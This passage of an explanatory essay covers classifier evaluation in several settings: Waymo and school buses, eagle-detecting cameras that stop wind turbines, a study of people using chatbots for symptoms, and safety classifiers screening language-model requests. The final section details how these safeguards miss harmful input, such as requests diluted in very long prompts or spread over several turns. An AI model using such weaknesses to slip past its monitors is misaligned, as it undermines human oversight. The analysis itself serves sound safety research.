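- The driving conditions may differ. A car that drives on wide, dry roads faces an easier task than one in a crowded city centre.
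- The way events enter the record may differ. Companies vary in how much they learn about a crash, and several reports can describe the same one.

They propose that analysts write an "evaluation contract" stating these assumptions before making a comparison. It would define the ability, the event, the opportunities for that event, the conditions, the source of the data, and the system or people used for comparison.

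The argument is sound, but it should not be a reason to ignore reports. A media report of one Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta prompted NHTSA's first investigation, even without a denominator. A single illegal pass shows that a car can make that error, but showing that the correction worked, or that Waymo's cars do better than people, requires the fuller comparison.

The data needed to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers around school buses probably exist. Waymo's logs should show how often its cars met a bus with active signals and how often they stayed stopped until the signals ended. The cameras on Austin's buses already record vehicles that pass illegally, whether or not a person is driving. If the school district also counted the human drivers who stopped, researchers could compare the two groups at the same bus stops and times of day.

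## Cameras that stop wind turbines for eagles

Some wind farms use cameras to reduce eagle deaths. The cameras have to recognise an eagle early enough to stop a turbine several hundred metres away, much as a self-driving car has to recognise a hazard early enough to stop itself. Soaring birds and wind farm developers both favour windy places. American law protects bald and golden eagles, so a company whose turbines kill them risks prosecution.

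Some operators pay people to watch for large birds and order turbine shutdowns. This halved griffon vulture deaths at 13 wind farms in southern Spain, according to research cited in *Eagles enter rotor‐swept zones of wind turbines at rates that vary* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2021). IdentiFlight, made by the American company Boulder Imaging, is meant to do the same job automatically.

Each IdentiFlight tower has a ring of eight fixed cameras that detect movement in all directions. A high-resolution stereo camera then turns towards the moving object, estimates its distance and takes several photographs a second. Software classifies objects up to about 1,000 metres away as eagles or not eagles.

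At Top of the World, a 110-turbine wind farm in Wyoming, the software can stop a turbine only if it gives a confidence score of at least 90% that a bird is an eagle. It then orders a stop if the bird is within 150 metres of the turbine, or if it is between 150 and 350 metres away and on course to reach the blades within a set time. The operator, Duke Energy, can change these settings.

### The first field test

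Duke tried four IdentiFlight towers at Top of the World in August and September 2016. *Automated monitoring for birds in flight* (McClure, Martinson and Allison, 2018) compared them with four experienced observers, each watching the same area as one tower. The observers counted every bird of kestrel size or larger within 1,000 metres, in four sessions a day. IdentiFlight detected 1,224 of the 1,277 birds they recorded (96%), and another 5,958 that they missed.

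To test identification, raptor biologists examined IdentiFlight's photographs of the 1,224 birds that both had detected. They could classify 1,162 of the birds, but the photographs of the other 62 were too blurry.

| | IdentiFlight | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Eagles correctly identified, out of 149 | 140 | 102 |
| Other birds called eagles, out of 1,013 | 287 | 21 |

IdentiFlight missed 6% of the eagles, while the observers missed about a third. But it misclassified 28% of the other birds as eagles, most often turkey vultures, red-tailed hawks and ravens, so two-thirds of the birds it classified as eagles were other species. Its developers had accepted false alarms in order to miss fewer eagles.

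The test probably made identification look easier than it is in use. The biologists judged only birds that a person had also seen. Those birds were 383 metres away on average, compared with 554 metres for the birds that people missed. The accuracy figures also leave out the 62 blurry cases, like the ungradable photographs in the eye-screening studies. Boulder Imaging helped to fund the research and matched the observers' records to those from its own system.

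### How far away the cameras must recognise an eagle

Turbine blades are heavy and take time to slow down. As with a car's stopping distance, the warning distance depends on speed and delay:

distance needed = flight speed × (time to recognise the eagle + time to slow the blades)

The time a turbine takes to slow varies greatly between sites. It was as little as 20 seconds in Wyoming but averaged about 60 seconds at the Manzana wind farm in California (Duerr, Parsons and colleagues, 2023, *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines*). In the Wyoming test, IdentiFlight took a median of 0.4 seconds to classify a bird as an eagle. An operator in Tasmania has said the cameras follow a bird for seven seconds while the software classifies it. The table assumes, for illustration, that an eagle flies straight at a turbine at 15 metres per second (54 km/h).

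| Time to recognise the eagle | Blades slow in 20 seconds | Blades slow in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | 306 m | 906 m |
| 7 seconds | 405 m | 1,005 m |

These distances are well within the cameras' range for turbines that slow quickly, but close to its limit or beyond it for those that slow gradually. In the Wyoming test, half of the birds that IdentiFlight classified as eagles were less than 793 metres from the nearest tower at the time. For a turbine that needed 906 metres of warning, most of those identifications would have come too late, even with a camera right beside it.

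A camera usually stands some distance from the turbine, which can shorten the warning further. Duerr and colleagues counted a turbine at Manzana as fully covered if everything within 600 metres of it was in range of a camera. An eagle flying at 15 metres per second covers 600 metres in 40 seconds, which is 20 seconds less than the blades needed.

Identification also becomes harder with distance. If an eagle's wings span 90 pixels at 300 metres, they span 30 at 900 metres, and the bird covers a ninth of the area in the picture. Haze obscures more detail. The Wyoming observers worked only when visibility exceeded 800 metres, so the test did not measure accuracy in thicker haze. McClure and colleagues found no sign that IdentiFlight missed more eagles at greater distances, but with only nine misses they could hardly have detected such a pattern.

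The later settings at Top of the World seem to have allowed too little time for some birds. A fast eagle heading straight for the blades would trigger a stop only 10 seconds before reaching them, which Duke increased to 15 seconds in September 2019. The blades needed at least 20 seconds to stop, so they would still have been turning when the bird arrived, although a partial slowdown may have improved its chances. Ordering stops earlier would give the blades more time, but would also stop turbines for more birds that were going to turn away.

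### A year of simulated stops in California

Duerr and colleagues recorded the stops that two IdentiFlight towers at Manzana would have triggered between June 2018 and June 2019, without slowing any turbines. The software correctly classified 77% of eagle images and 85% of other images. These are percentages of images, taken about once a second, so they are not directly comparable with the Wyoming figures, which are based on birds. An eagle that the software missed in one image could still trigger a stop a second later.

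The developers changed the software several times during the year. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Period | Eagle images missed | Other images called eagles | All images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 9% | 15% | 85% |
| First neural network | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Same network, lenses fouled by an oily film | 35% | 9% | 89% |
| New lenses, network partly overridden | 16% | 23% | 78% |
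| Upgraded network | 10% | 16% | 84% |

The first neural network had the best overall accuracy, but it missed nearly a third of the eagle images. Its developers had tried to stop it from mistaking ravens for eagles, and it became worse at recognising eagles. Only 7% of the images showed eagles, so these misses had little effect on overall accuracy, and a buyer who relied on that figure would have picked one of the worst versions for protecting eagles.

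Over the whole year, the system would have triggered 850 stops for eagles and 5,439 for other birds and objects, mostly ravens. Ravens are far more common than eagles in the area. An earlier winter survey of the deserts of southern California found more than 140 ravens for every golden eagle.

### Energy lost to false stops

The false stops at Manzana added up to 301 hours, compared with 54 hours of stops for eagles. But the 301 hours were spread over 21 turbines, so they would have taken up only 0.16% of the turbines' combined 184,000 or so hours in the year. At full power, the lost output would have been about 450 megawatt-hours. The actual loss would be higher, because 13 of the turbines were only partly in view and a real turbine takes time to restart. Frequent stops also add to wear.

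Many stops for real eagles are unnecessary too. Only 13 of the 850 stops at Manzana were for eagles that entered the area swept by the blades. At Top of the World, McClure and colleagues found that 29.5% of the birds identified as eagles within 150 metres of a turbine later entered that area. The share ranged from 19% at the safest turbine to 45% at the riskiest, so an operator could save energy by using stricter settings only where the risk is high. *Movement Models to Predict Low‐Altitude Flight of Soaring Birds* proposes using wind data to simulate an approaching eagle's possible paths and stopping only the turbines the eagle is likely to reach.

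The equipment is also expensive. BirdGuides' *Smart cameras that pause wind turbines reduce eagle deaths* gives an installation fee of £110,000 and maintenance costs of about £6,000 a year. If those prices are per tower, installing the 47 towers at Top of the World would have cost about £5 million.

### Eagle deaths before and after

Duke began using IdentiFlight to control turbines at Top of the World in August 2018. *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2021) compared eagle deaths there with deaths at Campbell Hill, a wind farm 15 km away without the system. Deaths fell by 63% at Top of the World and rose by 113% at Campbell Hill.

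The researchers used the untreated site, where deaths rose by 113%, to estimate what would have happened at Top of the World without the cameras. With the same rise, deaths there would have reached 2.13 times their earlier level. They actually fell to 0.37 times the earlier level, which is about 17% of the expected deaths, or a reduction of about 83%. The study reported a reduction of 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 89%.

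Eagles at Top of the World already had some protection in the earlier years, because Duke had employed people to order turbine stops for them since 2014. The study therefore compares the cameras with human observers, which makes a large reduction more impressive if it is real.

### The dispute over the result

Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, argued that errors had greatly exaggerated the size and precision of the cameras' effect on eagle deaths. They corrected the estimate to a 50% reduction, with an interval from an 89% reduction to a 159% increase. The cameras might therefore have prevented most deaths or made no difference, or deaths might have more than doubled.

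Their main objection was that the study compared four years before the cameras with only one year after them and ignored normal year-to-year variation. The original team had already published a revised analysis, *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2022), which shows how few deaths were involved. It covers 66 turbines of the same model at each site and leaves out the year when Duke was installing the towers.

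| Eagle carcasses found | August 2014 to July 2018 | August 2019 to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the World | 18 | 2 |
| Campbell Hill | 7 | 4 |

The second period made up about 26% of the total time. If the death rate at Top of the World had not changed, the chance of finding two or fewer of the 20 carcasses in that period would be roughly 8%. Natural variation between good and bad years would make that chance higher. The fall in deaths is suggestive, but it could be due to chance.

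The choice of comparison site matters even more. Carcasses at Campbell Hill, which had no cameras, fell from seven to four. The same proportional change at Top of the World would have reduced its count from 18 to about 10.3. Searchers found two there, about 81% fewer. If they had found two carcasses at Campbell Hill instead of four, the same method would give a reduction of 61%.

Huso and Dalthorp objected to assuming that the change at Campbell Hill would have been repeated exactly at Top of the World. The original team replied in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2023) that the critics' estimate ignored Campbell Hill, the untreated site. Both objections have merit. A nearby site can show a change in weather or prey that affects both wind farms, and the 2022 analysis found that their yearly death rates had seemed to rise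 and fall together before the cameras were installed. But with so few carcasses, the comparison adds a lot of random error.

Searchers do not find every carcass, so researchers must estimate how many they missed. At Campbell Hill, the untreated site, the interval between searches rose from 30 days to 56 in the second period, and searches stopped from August to October 2020. The estimated chance of finding a carcass fell from 92% to 74%, and the second figure could have been as low as 40% or as high as 93%. Four carcasses might therefore represent about four deaths or as many as ten. A higher estimate of deaths at this site makes the cameras look more effective.

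Huso and Dalthorp also asked why the 2021 study left out seven of 42 reported deaths. The original team replied that those carcasses were found by chance or outside the search areas. Excluding them is reasonable, because nobody can estimate how many similar carcasses went unnoticed. Huso and Dalthorp's objection to the date dividing "before" from "after" is weaker against the 2022 analysis, which excludes the installation year.

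In their 2022 analysis, McClure and colleagues acknowledged that their original interval had been too narrow and estimated an 85% reduction in eagle deaths, with an interval from 12% to 100%. A true reduction of 50% would fall within both their revised interval and their critics' interval. The cameras probably did reduce deaths at Top of the World, but the data are not enough to tell whether the reduction was small or nearly complete.

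### Later results from Tasmania

Cattle Hill, a 48-turbine wind farm in Tasmania, was the first in the southern hemisphere to install IdentiFlight, according to Gifford (2025) in *Annual Environmental Review 2025*. The bird at risk there is the Tasmanian wedge-tailed eagle. In 2023 the operator, Goldwind, upgraded the system to remove a blind spot. One tower is 30 metres high so that its cameras can see over the trees.

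A turbine at Cattle Hill killed an eagle in October 2024, but in mid-2025 Goldwind's Medard Boutry told a conference that the wind farm had gone more than a year and a half without an eagle death. He also said that stopping turbines for eagles reduced generation by less than 1%. RenewEconomy's *Wind farm bird protection continues to cut eagle deaths* reported his claims and later corrected the one about deaths. Bembrick (2025), in *Annual Compliance Report 2025*, also records one death in the year to August 2025 and labels it "Mortality Incident 9". If the numbering began when the turbines started up in November 2019, there were nine incidents in about five years.

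One death in a year is weak evidence that the cameras work. Cattle Hill has had IdentiFlight since it opened, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Boutry said that eagle activity had increased since construction began, which would make the low death count more impressive. At Musselroe, another Tasmanian wind farm, Boulder Imaging reported no deaths in the system's first year. But a site that normally lost two eagles a year would have a 14% chance of losing none in a given year even if the cameras did nothing.

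Smallwood and Bell (2020) add that finding no carcasses may mean only that searchers missed them. Cattle Hill reduces this problem by searching with trained dogs.

### How much data a firm answer would need

Huso and Dalthorp want several more years of data from several sites, and a rough calculation supports this. Searchers found 4.5 dead eagles a year at Top of the World before the cameras were installed. At that rate, a single wind farm would need about ten years of data from before installation and ten from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of deaths. Ten such wind farms could together record the same number of deaths with one year before and one year after. Variation between years would increase the amount of data needed.

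Near misses would give an answer sooner. IdentiFlight recorded 3,015 flights into the area swept by the blades at Top of the World in 11 months, although some of those birds were probably not eagles. By matching each flight with the speed of the blades at that moment, operators could measure how often a turbine had slowed before the bird arrived. They would still need human observers or satellite tags to count the eagles that the cameras missed.

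## Members of the public using a chatbot to judge medical symptoms

IdentiFlight's software can stop a turbine without human approval, but a chatbot that gives medical advice depends on the user to describe the symptoms, understand the reply and act on it.

Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to write a reply. People with symptoms often use chatbots as classifiers, to find out which illness they might have and how urgently they need care. Researchers can give a model a case directly, then have a person consult the same model about the same case, and compare the results.

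### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues made this comparison with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026, but they collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are old by current standards.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each. Each scenario included irrelevant details, as a real patient's story would. Participants imagined they were the patient and chose one of five levels of care: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition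 from a list drawn up by four other doctors.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in about 47% of cases. Even so, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than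 the control group to say they would recommend LLMs for medical purposes.

Adam Mahdi, whose Oxford laboratory ran the study, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it" (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). His explanation fits the results on identifying conditions, but it fits those on choosing a level of care less well, because a user who followed the models perfectly would still have chosen the wrong level 44% of the time.

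The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between models and participants in identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, and wrong guesses had no penalty, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for all the relevant ones probably named more. The scoring does not explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users, since both groups answered the same questions.

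### Where the information was lost

The researchers also checked how often a relevant condition came up at any point in the conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when tested without users. They named one in about 69% of conversations with users, but users included one in their final answer less than 35% of the time. So roughly half of the relevant suggestions were left out of the final answers. The share left out may be larger, because some users could have thought of a relevant condition themselves.

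When tested without users, Command R+ was the weakest of the three models at naming conditions. In conversations with users, it mentioned a relevant condition most often, although its lead was within the margin of error. But its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. A buyer choosing between the models could have picked a different one at each stage of testing.

To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

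The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. Two people with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and told the other, who had also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care. Doctors treat a sudden onset as a warning sign, but a patient can't be expected to know that, and the other symptoms were alarming enough to warrant a question about how the headache began.

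Users then had to choose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones. Hospital staff who receive a sepsis alert have an easier task, because they have medical training and can examine the patient.

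### What exam questions and simulated users predicted

Developers often test medical knowledge with MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' results, scenario by scenario. The scores and results were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Some scenarios had few matching questions (tinnitus had only six), which would weaken any correlation, but small samples can't explain why the models almost always scored higher than their users.

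Simulated users are a cheaper alternative to recruiting people. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. The models on their own chose the right level of care almost as often, in 56.3% of cases, so the simulation did not reproduce the drop in accuracy on this question that occurred with people.

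The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients chose the right level of care 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, people did so only about 3 points more often. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' results. Simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

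Better simulators may be possible. For *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues collected 11,000 real health conversations, many of which lack context or contain leading questions. The simulator in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses counts from that collection to imitate how people talk to chatbots, and it controls how much a simulated user discloses in the first message. This addresses one of the failures seen at Oxford. But the simulated conversations are meant for training a model and end with a message from the user, so they don't include a final decision by the user that could be compared with a real person's.

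### Objections to the scenarios

The participants weren't ill, so they could not notice a new symptom or check where it hurt when the chatbot asked, and they earned £2.25 whatever they answered. A frightened patient might describe the problem more fully and read the reply more carefully, or might do both worse. The scenarios made the task easier in one respect, because they clearly described the relevant symptoms, which real patients have to identify for themselves. The results could therefore overstate or understate how well real patients would do. This matters less for the comparison with the control group, whose members weren't ill either and were paid no more.

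The study also measured whether participants chose the care that doctors recommended, not how their choices would affect their health. Going to an emergency department when the doctors recommended an ambulance counted as a mistake, just as staying at home did, although staying at home would usually be far more dangerous. Bean and colleagues reported separately that people in all groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. Invented cases were a reasonable choice for a first trial because bad advice could not harm anyone.

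### Newer models

OpenAI told The Star, in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), that its current models are significantly better at answering health questions and that it has phased out the one in the study. But that model already named a relevant condition in nearly every case when tested alone. If users' scores stayed in the same proportion to the model's, a model that always named one would raise them only from about 34% to 36%. A newer model would help more by asking better questions or giving clearer advice.

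Chatbots had more room to improve in advising on the level of care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models, including o4-mini from 2025, on 45 written cases with three possible levels of care. The best model chose the right level 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. In a test with 60 written cases, each in 16 variations, its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) notes that in borderline cases, adding that family or friends had played down the symptoms shifted the advice, mostly towards less urgent care. Real users may well add such remarks.

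OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use, because people are meant to ask follow-up questions and give more context (reported by Advisory Board, 2026). That is a fair criticism of a test without human users, but the Oxford results suggest that many people would not supply the missing context unless the chatbot asked for it.

A trial at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China comes closest to repeating the Oxford comparison with newer models. It randomly assigned people to either the Chinese LLM DeepSeek or a search engine, according to its registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah. The trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, according to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, but no results appear to have been published.

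### People with their own symptoms

Doctors ask about relevant details that patients don't volunteer. In a 1975 study cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final one in 66 of 80 patients. Ordinary chatbots have asked far fewer questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a Google study in which people asked about their own health, the ordinary chatbot's first reply contained no question 90.1% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a version designed to seek context.

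*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such questions improve the diagnosis. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis, and their lists of five possible diagnoses were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version's. Interviews with standard medical questions did about as well as those in which the model chose its own.

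This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover much of the information users leave out. The reference standard was weaker because it relied on users reporting what a clinician had told them, and only 1,228 (9%) did. The study also scored the chatbot's list, so it could not detect the second loss found at Oxford, which occurred between the chatbot's reply and the user's decision.

In a smaller Google study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic talked to AMIE, a system built on Gemini 2.5, up to five days before an appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's records eight weeks later, in 90% of cases. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Doctors corrected or added to as many as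 six conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the later journal version.

The study had no comparison group, and clinic staff had already excluded emergencies. The patients' doctors also received AMIE's list before the appointment, which could have influenced the diagnosis that later served as the reference standard. Most importantly, every patient already had an appointment, so none of them had to decide whether to seek care, a decision that people in the Oxford study often got wrong.

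### Assumptions that conversations can test

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that even a well-designed healthcare benchmark can't measure everything that matters in use. They divide a benchmark's assumptions into two kinds.

- Task assumptions concern the conversation. A benchmark might assume, for example, that users give complete information in a single message. Researchers can test this by collecting real conversations and comparing them with the benchmark's.
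- Outcome assumptions concern what happens because of the conversation. A benchmark might assume that the user follows the advice, or that an answer doctors approve of leads to better health. Testing these requires data on people's decisions or health.

More formally, a task assumption holds if prompts and replies have the same joint distribution in the benchmark and in use. Raman and colleagues write the whole gap as an approximate sum, in which each Γ is the change in performance due to one assumption:

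performance in use − performance on the benchmark = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

They applied this to the Oxford data on naming conditions. Accuracy fell from 95% with the doctors' full scenarios to 83% with single messages written by participants, and to 64% with whole conversations. This 31-percentage-point drop is the task gap, which a better benchmark could reveal. The further 30-point drop, to 34%, is the outcome gap.

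The second step is surprising, since a longer conversation should give the model more information. Perhaps some users steered the model towards a wrong idea, or the model answered their latest question instead of listing possible conditions. The split between the first two steps depends on the order in which the researchers change the assumptions. The outcome gap is what was left over, so it includes any other difference between the tests, such as people naming fewer conditions than models do. Raman and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration from a single study, and the nearly equal halves may not recur in other studies.

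The distinction is still useful for deciding what data to collect. HealthChat-11K, the collection by Paruchuri and colleagues, can be used to measure how much people tell a chatbot, but not whether they then went to a doctor. In a Polish survey, *Generative AI use before medical visits*, 144 of the 519 people (27.7%) who had consulted AI before a medical visit said they had at some point skipped a visit because the AI's reply suggested they didn't need one. Many of them may have been right, but judging that would require knowing what illness each person turned out to have.

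A trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities collected outcomes of this kind, although its users were clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had an LLM and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, with no significant difference after adjustment. All 9,691 patients in the trial had come to a clinic, so a similar trial of chatbots for the public would also have to follow people who decided to stay at home.

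## Classifiers that screen requests to language models

When Anthropic released its language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many people who asked it about biology or their health got an answer from a weaker model. A classifier had flagged their questions as possible requests for dangerous help.

Developers use such classifiers to reduce the number of serious attacks, because a model that can help design a drug or repair software may also help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. They train the models to decline dangerous requests, but this training sometimes fails, so they add a classifier as a separate check. The classifier may be a second language model that reads the conversation or a small detector that monitors the main model's internal activity. When it flags a request, the system can refuse the request, send it to a weaker model or pass it to a person for review.

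### False alarms in a billion requests

Like guns in schools, harmful requests are very rare. If one request in 100,000 were harmful and a classifier flagged 95% of those, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful requests in a billion.

| False alarm rate | Legitimate requests stopped | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 500,000 | 1.9% |
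| 0.001% | 10,000 | 49% |

Most flags would be correct only if the false alarm rate fell below 0.00095%, or about one in 105,000 harmless requests. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier had reached this rate, a developer would need to test it on more than 300,000 harmless requests with no false alarms.

Even a low false alarm rate affects many people. If false alarms occur at random in 0.05% of requests, someone who sends 1,000 requests a year has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm that year. In practice, false alarms are concentrated among people who work on sensitive subjects.

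### Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's method starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what a classifier should allow and block. The rules might allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes many examples of allowed and blocked content, and developers use them to train two classifiers. One checks requests, and the other checks answers as the main model writes them.

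Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They had prioritized catching harmful requests over convenience. They then expanded the list of harmless content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. With the original rules, the improved classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic.

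Another version, with rules about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this increase was not statistically significant. This version also required 23.7% more computation.

The best-known safety result comes from the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from it. Sharma and colleagues used automated tests to evaluate a different version, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Quoting the 3,000 hours alongside the 0.38 points combines results from two different systems.

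The average also hides large differences between users. The false alarm rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, but 26% on the much harder ones in GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. At 26%, a chemist who asked ten such questions a day would get two or three false alarms.

### Detectors that read internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe is a logistic regression, like Epic's first sepsis model, and turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability of harm:

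probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe requires almost no extra computation.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's newer system, in which a probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second language model. That model reads the request and the answer together, and the system uses a weighted average of the model's and the probe's scores to decide whether to block. In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow deployment", which records flags without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of requests.

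At these rates, the probe would send 55 million of every billion requests to the second model, and the system would refuse 500,000. Most of the probe's false alarms therefore result only in some extra computing. The table compares this system with earlier versions.

| System | Added computing cost (previous system = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous system: separate checks of requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
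| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the last system adds about 1% to computing costs and reduces refusals of harmless queries by 87%. That reduction is relative to the 0.38 points from 2025, which came from a small sample with an older model. Compared with the previous system in the table, refusals fell by about 32%. The new system refuses slightly more traffic than the two intermediate versions, but its computing costs are much lower.

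The 0.05% figure includes any correct flags as well as false alarms. But if harmful requests are as rare as in the invented example, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the figure is close to the false alarm rate.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first two systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On real traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. These rates were roughly on the scale of the WildChat rate, but one system refused almost twice as many requests as the other, a difference that did not show up on WildChat. A probe that was set to the same 0.1% also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

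### The shift from short to very long inputs

Google DeepMind faced a larger distribution shift when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested the probes on other kinds of input, including prompts of around 900,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) made up mostly of harmless computer code.

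| Detector | Short harmful inputs missed | Very long harmful inputs missed | Very long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores of single tokens (20-part version) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
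| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging dilutes the evidence of a harmful request in a long input. A 100-token request makes up one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token input, so it barely affects the average.

Using the highest score avoids dilution but gives a long input many more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million got a very high score by accident, independently of the others, a 1,000-token input would have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token input would have a 59% chance.

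Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens and taking the highest average worked much better, because a single odd token had less influence. Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues also found that passing about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a second check gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide.

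The ten-token probe missed 26% of harmful conversations where the intent emerged over several turns. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad reliability requires varied training data as well as a better design. The probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of harmless security questions, such as how a famous data breach happened. Google has since used these findings in the probes that screen requests to Gemini.

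### Claude Fable 5 after release

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. This fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive than a refusal would, because the user still gets an answer.

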